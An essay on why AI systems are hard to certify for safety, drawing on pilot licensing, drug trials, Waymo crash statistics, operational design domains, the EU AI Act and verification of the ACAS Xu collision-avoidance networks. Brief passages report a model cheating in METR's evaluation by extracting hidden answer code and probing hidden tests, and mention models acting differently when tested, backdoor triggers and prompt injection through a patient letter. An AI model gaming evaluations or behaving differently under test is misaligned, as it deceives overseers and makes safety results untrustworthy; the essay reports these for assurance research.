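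A test result applies to real use only if the test inputs resemble those the system will meet. Engineers call the probability distribution of those inputs the operational profile. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines a trained model's failure probability as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong, so it depends on the profile. Suppose a runway detector misses 10% of snowy runways and 0.01% of clear ones. If 1% of the test images show snow, it misses about 1 runway in 900. For an airline that meets snow on 20% of its landings, the same detector would miss about 1 in 50. Generality is the main threat here, since nobody knows the operational profile of a general-purpose model. A model that can recognise a test may also behave differently during it, in which case no set of tests would represent ordinary use.

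The trials must also be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second during a two-minute approach produces 3,600 images, but they all show one runway in one light, so they are worth little more than a single trial. Running them through a frozen model again adds no evidence. With readable code, a reviewer can see which inputs follow the same path and choose tests that follow different paths. A reviewer can't do this with an opaque model, so testers cannot be sure how many different cases their images contain.

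Each change to the system puts earlier test results in doubt. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to be confident in a repair seems to be a long run without failures afterwards. Of the three obstacles, learned behaviour contributes most to this problem, because retraining can alter the whole network and a network that learns in service keeps changing.

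An adversary chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random. Three billion random trials would almost certainly miss a backdoor triggered only by one randomly chosen 128-bit string. Opacity keeps a reviewer from finding the trigger by inspection, and generality gives an attacker more kinds of input to try.

Finally, testing depends on recognising when the system fails. When people label the correct answer for each test case, their mistakes limit how low a failure rate the test can support.

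### Licensing pilots

Human pilots have all three properties that make AI hard to certify, yet regulators license them. Pilots learn most of what they do, nobody can read flying skill from a brain, and the same person can also drive a car and do a tax return. In the United States, an airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flying, a written exam and a practical test. By the formula, 1,500 hours without an accident supports only a claim of fewer than one accident per 500 hours. That would be far too high a rate for an airline, so regulators' confidence must come from something other than the accident-free hours.

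Much of the confidence we get from testing a person comes from what people have in common. An examiner who watches a candidate land in a crosswind at one airport can expect the candidate to manage at another, because earlier pilots who passed the same test could do so. In Bayesian terms, the examiner starts with a strong prior that the candidate is competent, and the test mainly checks that this person is a normal member of a familiar population. Regulators also know that pilots get tired, drink, fall ill and age, and they have rules about all four, but nobody has a comparable list of weaknesses for a new neural network. D'Amour and colleagues found that even networks trained in the same way can differ widely in how well they recognise pixelated images, whereas a human pilot who recognises a runway on a clear day will almost certainly recognise a slightly blurred one.

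Licensing also continues after the test. Airline pilots return regularly for simulator checks and fly beside a colleague who can take over, while air traffic controllers watch their course. They can lose their licence or go to prison for recklessness, and they share the danger with their passengers. These safeguards can fail. In 2015 a licensed Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the airliner, killing all 150 people on board. His tests had measured his skill, but a lack of skill did not cause the crash.

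Regulators could give machines the same kind of exam. Nevada did something similar in 2012, when its officials road-tested a Google self-driving car before licensing it for trials on public roads. A machine has some advantages over a human candidate. Its developer can run thousands of copies through simulated engine fires and sensor failures, far more than any human could attempt, and a regulator can withdraw a faulty version from every aircraft at once.

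Copying also multiplies the harm from any weakness. If one pilot in a thousand would mishandle a certain alarm, few flights are at risk, but if a model would mishandle it, every aircraft that carries the model is at risk. At a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have 30 failures a year. Software does not fear punishment as a pilot does, although the threat of it may make the manufacturer more careful. A machine could sit the pilot's exam, but passing would be much weaker evidence because the machine does not come from a known population, as a human pilot does. The exam would have to be far longer, or a supervisor that does not share the machine's weaknesses would have to be ready to take over.

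### Approving medicines

Medicines are a closer comparison for an opaque product. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it works. Regulators can accept this because a randomised trial can test whether a drug works without explaining how. If researchers randomly assign patients to receive the drug or a placebo, and those given the drug recover more often than chance would explain, the drug probably works.

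The trial-count formula also applies to side effects. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular harm, its rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Rarer harms, and those that take years to develop, may appear only after approval. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, when a longer trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

A few thousand patients are enough for a drug trial mainly because regulators weigh a drug's harms against its benefits to people who are already ill. A 1 in 1,000 risk may be acceptable in a cancer drug but would be far too high in an autopilot. It also helps that every pill contains the same molecule, patients have broadly similar bodies, and one patient's reaction rarely affects another's. Approval covers a stated indication, meaning a particular disease, dose and group of patients. American doctors may still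 prescribe the drug for other purposes, but the trial results do not automatically apply to those uses. An AI model approved in this way would also need a stated indication, and its next version would need separate approval, as a new drug does.

### Driverless miles

The largest body of such evidence for a learned system comes from Waymo's driverless taxis. On 24 September 2026, Waymo extended its published record to the end of June, by which time its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

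| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo must report even trivial contacts to the federal road safety agency, while people often settle small crashes without calling the police. The company therefore concentrates its comparison with human drivers on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, which are recorded more completely in both sets of data. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because crash rates vary within a city, Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also raises the human figure to allow for the estimated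 32% of such crashes that police never record. It counts every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

The correction for unreported injuries is the most debatable step, but without it Waymo's rate would still be about three quarters lower than that of human drivers. The figures for serious injuries imply that Waymo had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A count that small could easily have been higher by chance, but even 9 crashes would have been 84% fewer.

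Waymo has a commercial interest in these numbers, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research body, reached a similar conclusion. In July 2026 it reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people would normally report to the police. According to Claims Journal (2026), the study compared 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles driven by people. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Injury crashes were 81% lower overall, very close to Waymo's own figure.

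Mileage can settle this question because human drivers crash often enough for their rate to be a testable standard. They have a serious crash about once every 4.8 million miles on these roads, so by the formula about 14 million miles without one would support a claim of a lower rate. Deaths are rarer, and Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare them. Aviation's standard of one failure in a billion hours would take much more driving to test. At an average of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's whole record amounts to about 14 million hours, and supporting a claim to meet that standard would take over 200 times as many.

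The crash record covers only the service Waymo has run in certain cities. Those cities have no appreciable snow, the comparison excludes freeways, and remote staff give the cars extra information in unusual situations. The record also pools many software releases, so it is better evidence of how Waymo develops and operates its cars than of how safe the current version is. Waymo accepts that these data cannot establish whether a new release is safe enough. It judges that before each release with tests and a structured safety argument. The crash record is a later check on that process, so the first passengers had to trust the process before any record existed.

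### A statistical certificate for black boxes

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a numerical test for AI systems before release. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then samples the system's behaviour and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than $\delta$. The test doesn't require access to the weights, and anyone can repeat it.

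A tool called RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of one input and records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a score would be high enough to count as a failure. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs of one category, such as pictures of pedestrians, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error.

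Levy and Perl illustrate this with an automatic braking system for cars and adopt aviation's limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour, but they report no measurements from such a system. They write that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the required sample size in advance, without giving the result. For a margin $m$ and an accepted risk of error $\alpha$, it is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2m^2}$$

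For $m = 10^{-9}$ at 99% confidence, $n$ is about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$. A computer checking a million images a second would take 73,000 years. Counting failure-free trials would require only 4.6 billion images at the same confidence, or about 77 minutes on the same computer. But those images would be simulated, so the certificate would depend on how closely simulated glare matches real glare and on how often drivers encounter glare.

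The bell curve could reduce the number of samples needed, but only by extrapolation. A probability of $10^{-9}$ lies six standard deviations from the middle of the curve, while a sample of 1,000 seldom contains anything beyond three and a half, so no test on that sample can show that the curve keeps its shape further out. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which RoMA came within 1% of exact counts on small collision-avoidance networks. In another experiment, on a language model given text with typing errors, it estimated 94.44% where the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small for most purposes, but it is 1.7 million times as large as the limit they want to certify.

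The method also measures something narrower than safety. As described for the braking system, it starts with images that the model classifies correctly and tests whether disturbances change the classification, so a pedestrian the model misses in a clear image would not count as a failure. Levy and Perl exclude attackers and unfamiliar inputs from the certificate, and they acknowledge that sampling could miss a small but catastrophic region. They also report that language models' scores often fail the bell-curve test when the disturbance is a typing error, which removes the formal guarantee.

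Their division of labour is still attractive, because it forces a public body to say how much failure it will accept before a developer reports how often the system fails. It would work better with a less ambitious limit and a simple count of failures on representative inputs. Pai gives an example from aviation, a camera system that warns pilots when they taxi toward a "no entry" sign. The pilots also watch for the signs themselves, so a missed warning counts as a minor failure, and the learned component may fail on no more than 2 in 10,000 flights. About 15,000 representative flights without a failure would support the claim that it meets this limit.

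## Breadth of task and environment

Fifteen thousand flights without a missed warning are good evidence of the taxiing camera's reliability only if they resemble future flights. Engineers can choose test flights that do, because an airline knows which airports it serves, how often it rains there and what a "no entry" sign looks like. The developer of a driverless car knows much less about the conditions the car will encounter, and the developer of a language model does not even know what people will ask it to do.

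### Open environments and open-ended tasks

A driverless car has one main task, to reach its destination without hitting anything, and a bystander can usually tell whether it has succeeded. The difficulty is in the environment. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, whose safety driver was looking at a phone, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB found that Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians in such a place. The sensors detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it stopped using its record of her earlier movements.

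A runway camera has a milder version of the same problem. It looks for one type of object, but in every light, season and state of repair.

A language model's environment is simple by comparison, since it takes in text and produces text, but its tasks vary widely. Users can ask the same model for a wedding speech, a tax calculation, a drug dose or a repair to a web server. Experts disagree about what counts as success in some of these tasks. A complete list of the conditions under which the model would run, such as the language and length of the prompt, would still leave out what the model is for.

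### Writing down where a runway camera may work

Engineers deal with an open environment by specifying an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The idea comes from driverless cars, and two standards, ISO 34503 and BSI PAS 1883, list attributes to consider. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) notes that people disagree about how detailed the list should be. For example, the type of asphalt affects a car's handling, but some authors would leave it out.

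*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) considers a camera that helps an aircraft land. Experts who know how the airline will use the aircraft first describe the landing approach with six parameters, three for the aircraft's position relative to the runway and three for its attitude. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a collection of runway images, gives ranges for all six.

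| Parameter | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance before the runway threshold | 6,000 m to 280 m |
| Sideways angle from the centreline | 3° left to 3° right |
| Angle of the path down to the runway | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Pitch | 15° nose-down to 5° nose-up |
| Roll, in the last 2,500 m | 10° either way |
| Yaw, in the last 2,500 m | 18.5° either way |

The designers measure the sideways angle from the threshold and the downward angle from a point 305 metres beyond it, so the permitted space is a cone that narrows toward the runway. When the aircraft is 6,000 metres away, it may be up to 314 metres to either side of the centreline and at a height of about 200 to 570 metres. At 280 metres away, it must be within 15 metres of the centreline and at a height of 18 to 53 metres.

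A full ODD would also cover the runway, the light and the weather. A cautious designer might allow only paved runways with standard markings, in daylight, with at least 5 kilometres of visibility and no snow on the ground.

An ODD has to describe how conditions depend on one another as well as their ranges. In the runway example, the permitted roll depends on the distance. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* calls the parameters and their ranges the taxonomy of an ODD, and the relations between them its ontology. The ontology is usually harder to write, because some of the relations involve processes as complicated as the weather.

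Once the boundary exists, developers can use it at three stages. Before training, they can sort the images into cells by distance, angle and light, and collect more wherever a cell is empty. During testing, they can sample every part of the cone, and the landing system must permit a landing from anywhere inside it. In flight, a monitor can compare the aircraft's state with the permitted ranges and return control to the pilots if any value is outside them.

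The monitor can easily check distance and pitch, because other instruments measure them. No instrument detects worn-away paint or a low sun behind the runway, so a monitor would have to detect these from the image itself, by checking whether it resembles the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes both kinds of monitor, but notes that developers usually choose machine learning because they cannot specify the domain completely.

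A written domain also omits whatever its writers overlooked. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, observe that it depends on human understanding of how conditions vary and where the system's limits lie. For example, the design of the Uber car did not account for people crossing roads away from crosswalks, although this is common.

### Drawing the boundary from recorded data

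If experts cannot list the conditions, developers can try to infer them from records of real operation. As a step towards this, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposed that aviation define its domains using parameters and categories of data that a product can encounter, rather than scenarios, which carmakers usually use. *Defining Operational Conditions* goes further and computes the domain's boundary.

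The method places a smooth bump on each recorded state $x_i$. The bump's height $\alpha_i(x)$ is 1 at the recorded state and falls toward 0 with distance from it. The method then combines the bumps into one score for any state $x$:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big)$$

If the bumps around two recorded states have heights of 0.6 and 0.5 at a new state, the new state's score is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. A state counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Developers use held-back records to choose a threshold that should exclude no more than, say, 10% of genuine states. If they also have examples of states that do not belong, the method narrows the nearby bumps until those examples score close to zero.

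The researchers tried this on prototypes of ACAS X, a new collision-avoidance system for aircraft, for which they already knew the correct domain. They used 622,110 recorded states for the part that advises pilots to climb or descend and 385,925 for the part that advises turns. Over 99% of the states the method accepted belonged to the domain. But at the chosen threshold it accepted only 59% of the states in the climb-or-descend domain and 46% of those in the turn domain, because the recorded flights included no states from large parts of either.

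A simpler approach is to draw a single outline around all the data, but the outline also encloses any gaps in the data. With one region removed from the records, the outline still accepted 55% of test points from that region. The bumps accepted 4%, or about half a percent once the method had examples from that region to exclude.

Rejecting too much is tolerable in a runway camera, since the pilots can land the aircraft themselves. It would be worse in a collision-avoidance system, where switching off during an encounter could be dangerous. A more serious limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that the boundary shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If an airline often lands with the sun in the camera, glare will be inside the derived domain even if the detector fails in it. Experts still have to decide whether each condition should be in the domain.

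### What a safety assessment needs to know

To assess an aircraft system, an analyst lists its functions and asks what would happen if each one stopped, acted wrongly or acted when it should not, in each phase of flight. The runway camera can miss the runway, report one that is not there or put the right one in the wrong place. The list for a driverless car is longer, but a team can still work through it. The only function that covers everything a language model does is "produce text", and its only failure is "produce the wrong text", from which the analyst cannot determine who could be hurt.

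Testers then need an operational profile. The airline's timetable and weather archives supply most of the profile for a runway camera. A driverless taxi company can measure one city but has to start again in the next. The developer of a language model can sample past conversations to build a profile of past use, but people keep finding new uses, and a better model leads them to try things that nobody attempted with the old one, so the product under test changes the profile.

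Finally, someone has to rate how severe each failure would be, and that depends on the use. If a model drops the word "not" from a summary of a film review, the mistake is a nuisance, but in a hospital letter that tells a patient not to combine two medicines, it could be fatal. An aircraft manufacturer would derive the design assurance level from the severity of the failure, but this error has no single severity. Assuming the worst case throughout would apply Level A, the strictest level, even to writing a wedding speech.

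An open environment therefore undermines mainly the second of these inputs, the profile, while open-ended tasks undermine all of them. The same difficulty affects safety cases, the structured arguments that nuclear, defence and car companies use to justify the safety of their systems. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), the claim in a safety case is that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a given context. A general-purpose model has no specified context on which to base that claim.

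### One assessment for each use

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) concludes that a model that accepts any task needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use, because it has too many applications for its overall risk to be assessed. Most AI audits instead examine a model's general properties without considering where people will use it. Aviation regulators already certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf considers it unproductive to assume that evaluators must first find a way to test a general model on every conceivable task.

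Khlaaf adapts the ODD to AI by replacing roads and weather with five categories: the application, the people involved, the points where harm could enter or leave the system, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. For example, a hospital might want a language model to summarise discharge letters. The application is human health. The people include the nurses who read the summaries and the patients they describe. The entry point is the records system that supplies the text, and the exit point is the ward screen that displays the summary. The patients' age, language and disabilities may affect how well the model performs, and their medical data are an asset that needs protection. An analyst can then name a hazard, such as an allergy missing from a summary, and estimate its probability and severity.

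Khlaaf also separates safety from "value alignment", the aim of making a system do what people want. Doing what people want is a requirement like any other, and a system that meets its requirements can still cause harm, as MCAS did. So even an aligned model would need a risk assessment for the hospital.

This is convincing about hospitals, but some dangers fall outside any declared use. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, an attacker can exploit that ability whatever purpose is stated in the instruction manual. A nurse could also ask the hospital's summariser for a drug dose. An analyst can use the stated domain to decide which risks to assess, but stating a domain does not keep users inside it. Whether a general model can be confined by other means is a separate question.

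### How much the number of inputs matters

The opposing argument is that evaluators can say something useful about a general model without listing its uses, because its behaviour is regular enough to predict. Whether this is true depends on how well a test result predicts the model's behaviour on untested inputs.

The number of possible inputs certainly looks discouraging. If an operating domain has ten factors and each can take five values, there are

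$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

combinations. At one simulated approach per second, a computer would need 113 days to try each once, which is slow but feasible. A language model that reads prompts of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can receive

$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}$$

different prompts. Most of these are gibberish, but if even ten tokens are plausible at each step, $10^{100}$ sensible prompts remain, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

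These figures overstate the problem. When testers sample at random, the number of trials they need depends on the failure rate they want to rule out, not on how many inputs exist. A run of 299 successes supports a failure rate below 1 in 100 whether there are ten million possible inputs or $10^{470}$. However, the sample must follow the distribution of inputs the system will meet in use, so the missing operational profile is a more serious obstacle than the number of possible inputs.

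The count also overstates the testing needed if behaviour changes smoothly, because a test at one point then covers nearby points too. Suppose engineers could show that a runway detector's error changes by no more than 0.2 pixels for each metre along the approach. With tests every 10 metres, every point would be within 5 metres of a test, so its error could exceed the error measured there by at most 1 pixel. About 570 tests would cover the 5,720-metre approach, even though it contains infinitely many positions.

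Testing on a grid of conditions reduces the number of tests less as factors are added, because the grid has to be fine along every factor. Testers of ordinary software often cover every pair of values from different factors instead of every full combination. For ten factors with five values each, a few dozen well-chosen tests cover every pair, which is enough if no fault requires three or more conditions at once. A detector that fails only when snow, low sun and worn paint occur together could pass all of those tests.

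Engineers also need reason to believe that the system's behaviour is smooth. The heading-hold law is smooth because its formula is a straight line, whereas the five-unit network commanded a sudden 20 degrees of bank in a narrow band of temperature. For text, it is unclear which inputs count as close to each other. Adding "not" to a question reverses the right answer by changing a few letters, while a French translation should have the same answer even though almost every letter is different. A language model would have to behave smoothly with respect to meaning and difficulty, which are harder to measure than physical distance.

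### Predicting success from general abilities

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out that a model's average score predicts little about how it will do on a single question. At the time, models could solve hard university mathematics problems and still make mistakes in simple arithmetic, and a score of 79.8% on a mathematics contest did not show which questions a model would get wrong.

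Researchers wrote scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and understanding other minds. A language model used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for the highest. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions and defined a model's ability for each kind of demand as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

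Finally, they trained a simple program to predict, from the ratings alone, whether a given model would answer a given question correctly. The usual score for such a program is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For comparison, they trained a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions.

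| Questions to forecast | Forecast from ratings | Forecast from text | Average gap between predicted and actual success, from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 2 points |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 4 points |

The success of these forecasts is evidence that models' failures follow a pattern, since difficulty ratings would not help predict random failures on tasks the forecaster had never seen. The forecasts were less accurate on unfamiliar material, especially for models that reason at length before answering. The score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline to gaps in their question set, which had few very hard items and lacked some mixtures of demands, so a larger set might reduce the decline.

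Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary written after *Nature* published the work in 2026, reports that the method has about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 paper, however, 0.88 is GPT-4o's ranking score on familiar tasks, and the score falls to 0.83 on new benchmarks.

Forecasts of this quality would help a company choose a model for a job or decide which questions to pass to a person. They are far too coarse for a certifier who has to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 100,000. The scales also measure whether a model can succeed, but a safety assessment must cover what happens when it fails. The researchers suggest that others could add scales for traits that affect safety.

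A model with high general ability may still do inadequate work in a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capabilities.

### A moving target

The best-known attempt to put general ability on one scale comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In METR's original results, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. An update in November 2026 added much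 longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

One cause is that models become too capable for the tests. To locate a model's limit, evaluators need tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it passes. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, the estimate of its time horizon had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) had given an interval from under 2 hours to over 20.

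Models can also cheat. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer and used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. It attempted to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, and its result depended heavily on how evaluators detected and treated these attempts (METR, 2026).

The time people need for a task is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

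The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts. A forecaster can still use the trend, but a certifier deciding whether to approve a particular model needs to know that model's horizon. A certifier would also want to know the length of task at which the model almost never fails, whereas these horizons give the length at which it succeeds half the time.

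Much of what people ask of a general model, such as legal advice or a business plan, has no answer key, so no program can mark it. According to Newsroom America, METR gave models two tasks of this kind, designing new evaluations and grading philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models had risen within a year from clearly below the required standard for this task to borderline above it. The models graded arguments worse than people did. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

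### Two sets of rules in the EU

The European Union's AI Act regulates breadth in two ways. Its strictest general rules apply to systems according to their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions set out in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes screening job applicants, scoring credit and marking exams, or if it is a safety component of certain products that already need outside approval, such as lifts. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the risks of its intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. This approach is close to what Khlaaf asked for, but the duties have not yet taken effect.

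The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply however the models are used. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These rules provide oversight, but they do not certify that a model is safe for a stated use.

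Both sets of rules apply when someone turns a general model into a specific product. A company that sells a general chatbot for screening job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties of one. It is then responsible for a model that it did not train and whose workings it cannot interpret, using whatever documents the developer supplies. An office worker who pastes job applications into the same chatbot creates much the same risk, but a regulator has no declared purpose to examine.

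### Operating systems on airliners

Language models are learned and opaque as well as general, so the difficulty of certifying them does not show the effect of generality alone. Operating systems are a better test of that effect. On the Boeing 787, many functions that once had their own electronic boxes share a set of central computers. The operating system on those computers follows the ARINC 653 standard, which is meant to let unrelated programs run side by side without affecting one another.

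Each program gets a fixed area of memory and a fixed slot in a repeating schedule. Suppose the schedule lasts 100 milliseconds, with 30 for a flight display, 20 for fuel monitoring and 50 for a maintenance log. If the log program enters an endless loop, the operating system interrupts it at the end of its 50 milliseconds, and the display still runs on time. If the log program tries to write into the display's memory, the hardware blocks it.

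The operating system's developer writes requirements for each service the system offers and assures the system to the level of the most critical program it will run. The FAA has a procedure for accepting this evidence once and letting later projects reuse it. Each program's developer then does the same for that program at its own level, and the company that integrates the system shows that the slots and memory areas fit. The regulator's approval still covers the aircraft as a whole.

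This works without a list of future programs, because the claims about the platform do not mention what the programs do. For example, the truth of "No program can write to another's memory" does not depend on whether the programs monitor fuel or show films. Engineers can even prove such claims. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, matches its specification whatever programs run on it. The coverage premise holds because the conditions that matter are the service requests a program can make, which form a finite, written list.

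Generality alone does not prevent certification if engineers can specify the general part without knowing its uses. But an operating system does not do the work of the programs it runs, so the example shows only that a wide range of uses does little to hinder certification when the underlying functions are fixed. Whether engineers could certify a readable, hand-written system that performed thousands of different tasks itself remains untested, because no such system exists.

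A language model does the work of both the platform and the programs that run on it. When a hospital uses one to summarise letters, a few lines of instructions replace the separately assured program, and the model's training supplies the rest. The model also lacks the barriers that a platform puts between programs. A sentence hidden in a patient's letter can act as an instruction and change how the model treats a nurse's request, much as if one program could write into another's memory.

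## Narrow learned systems that can be assured

Operating systems show how far certification can get when a system is general but readable. Systems that are learned and opaque but do a single job test the reverse case. Of these jobs, engineers have studied aircraft collision avoidance the most.

### A decision table too large for the aircraft

Large airliners carry TCAS II, which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Its planned successor is the ACAS X family of systems, which includes ACAS Xu, a version for uncrewed aircraft that can also order turns. Engineers produced its rules by describing how aircraft move, assigning penalties to collisions and needless alerts, and having a computer find the advisory with the lowest expected penalty for every situation, rather than by writing the rules by hand.

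The method is called dynamic programming. For each state $s$ of an encounter and each advisory $a$, the computer calculates a score:

$$Q(s,a) = -c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of the advisory, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that it leads to state $s'$ a moment later. The last term is the score of the best advisory in $s'$. The computer starts at the end of an encounter, when it is clear whether the aircraft have collided, and works backward.

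Suppose a collision scores −10,000 and a turn advisory scores −5. One step before the aircraft pass, flying straight carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of collision, so it scores −10. Turning cuts the risk to 1 in 10,000 and scores −6, so the system advises a turn. If the risk of flying straight were 1 in 10,000, it would score −1 and the system would issue no advisory. The calculation for the step before then uses the better score.

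For ACAS Xu, a state consists of seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude, and the previous advisory. The system can give five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the full table of scores took hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers dropped grid points where the scores changed smoothly, but the remaining 120 million points, with five scores each, still needed over 2 gigabytes. Older avionics could hold about 120 megabytes, and certifying new computers for an aircraft is slow and expensive.

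Julian and his co-authors therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. Their first networks, trained to minimise squared error, were accurate on average but kept only 72% to 74% of the table's turn advisories, because the best two scores in a state can be very close. If the true scores are −6.0 and −6.2, errors of 0.15 in opposite directions can reverse their order. The researchers then increased the penalty for scoring the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high, which raised the figure to between 90% and 94%. The final networks needed about a thousandth of the table's storage. In simulated encounters they also did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, because they smoothed out errors caused by the table's coarse grid.

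Like the runway detector, these networks are learned and opaque, but they have a complete specification, which the runway detector lacks. The table gives the right answer for every state on the grid, and an engineer can defend any entry by repeating the calculation. People still have to validate the costs and the model of aircraft motion, because a table built on bad assumptions would precisely specify unsafe behaviour.

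### Proofs about chosen properties

The first major attempt to prove something about these networks used a program called Reluplex. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied it to an early prototype of ACAS Xu that had 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to equal altitude. Each network had 300 hidden units of the same kind as those in the five-unit heading-hold network.

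That small network also shows how such a proof works. Suppose a verifier has to prove that the network commands less than half a degree of bank when the heading error is zero. It looks for a temperature at which the network commands half a degree or more. With no heading error, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are zero, and only four patterns of the other units can occur as the temperature rises.

| Temperature $T$ | Units on | Output $y$ | Can $y$ reach 0.5? |
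|---|---|---|---|
| Up to −45 | none | 0 | no |
| −45 to −40 | $h_3$ | $4(T+45)$ | yes, from −44.875 |
| −40 to −35 | $h_3$, $h_4$ | $-4(T+35)$ | yes, up to −35.125 |
| Above −35 | $h_3$, $h_4$, $h_5$ | 0 | no |

Within each pattern the network is a linear formula, so standard methods can check it completely. The verifier finds the fault that the earlier tests missed. If the second and third rows had also been "no", the verifier would have proved the property for every temperature.

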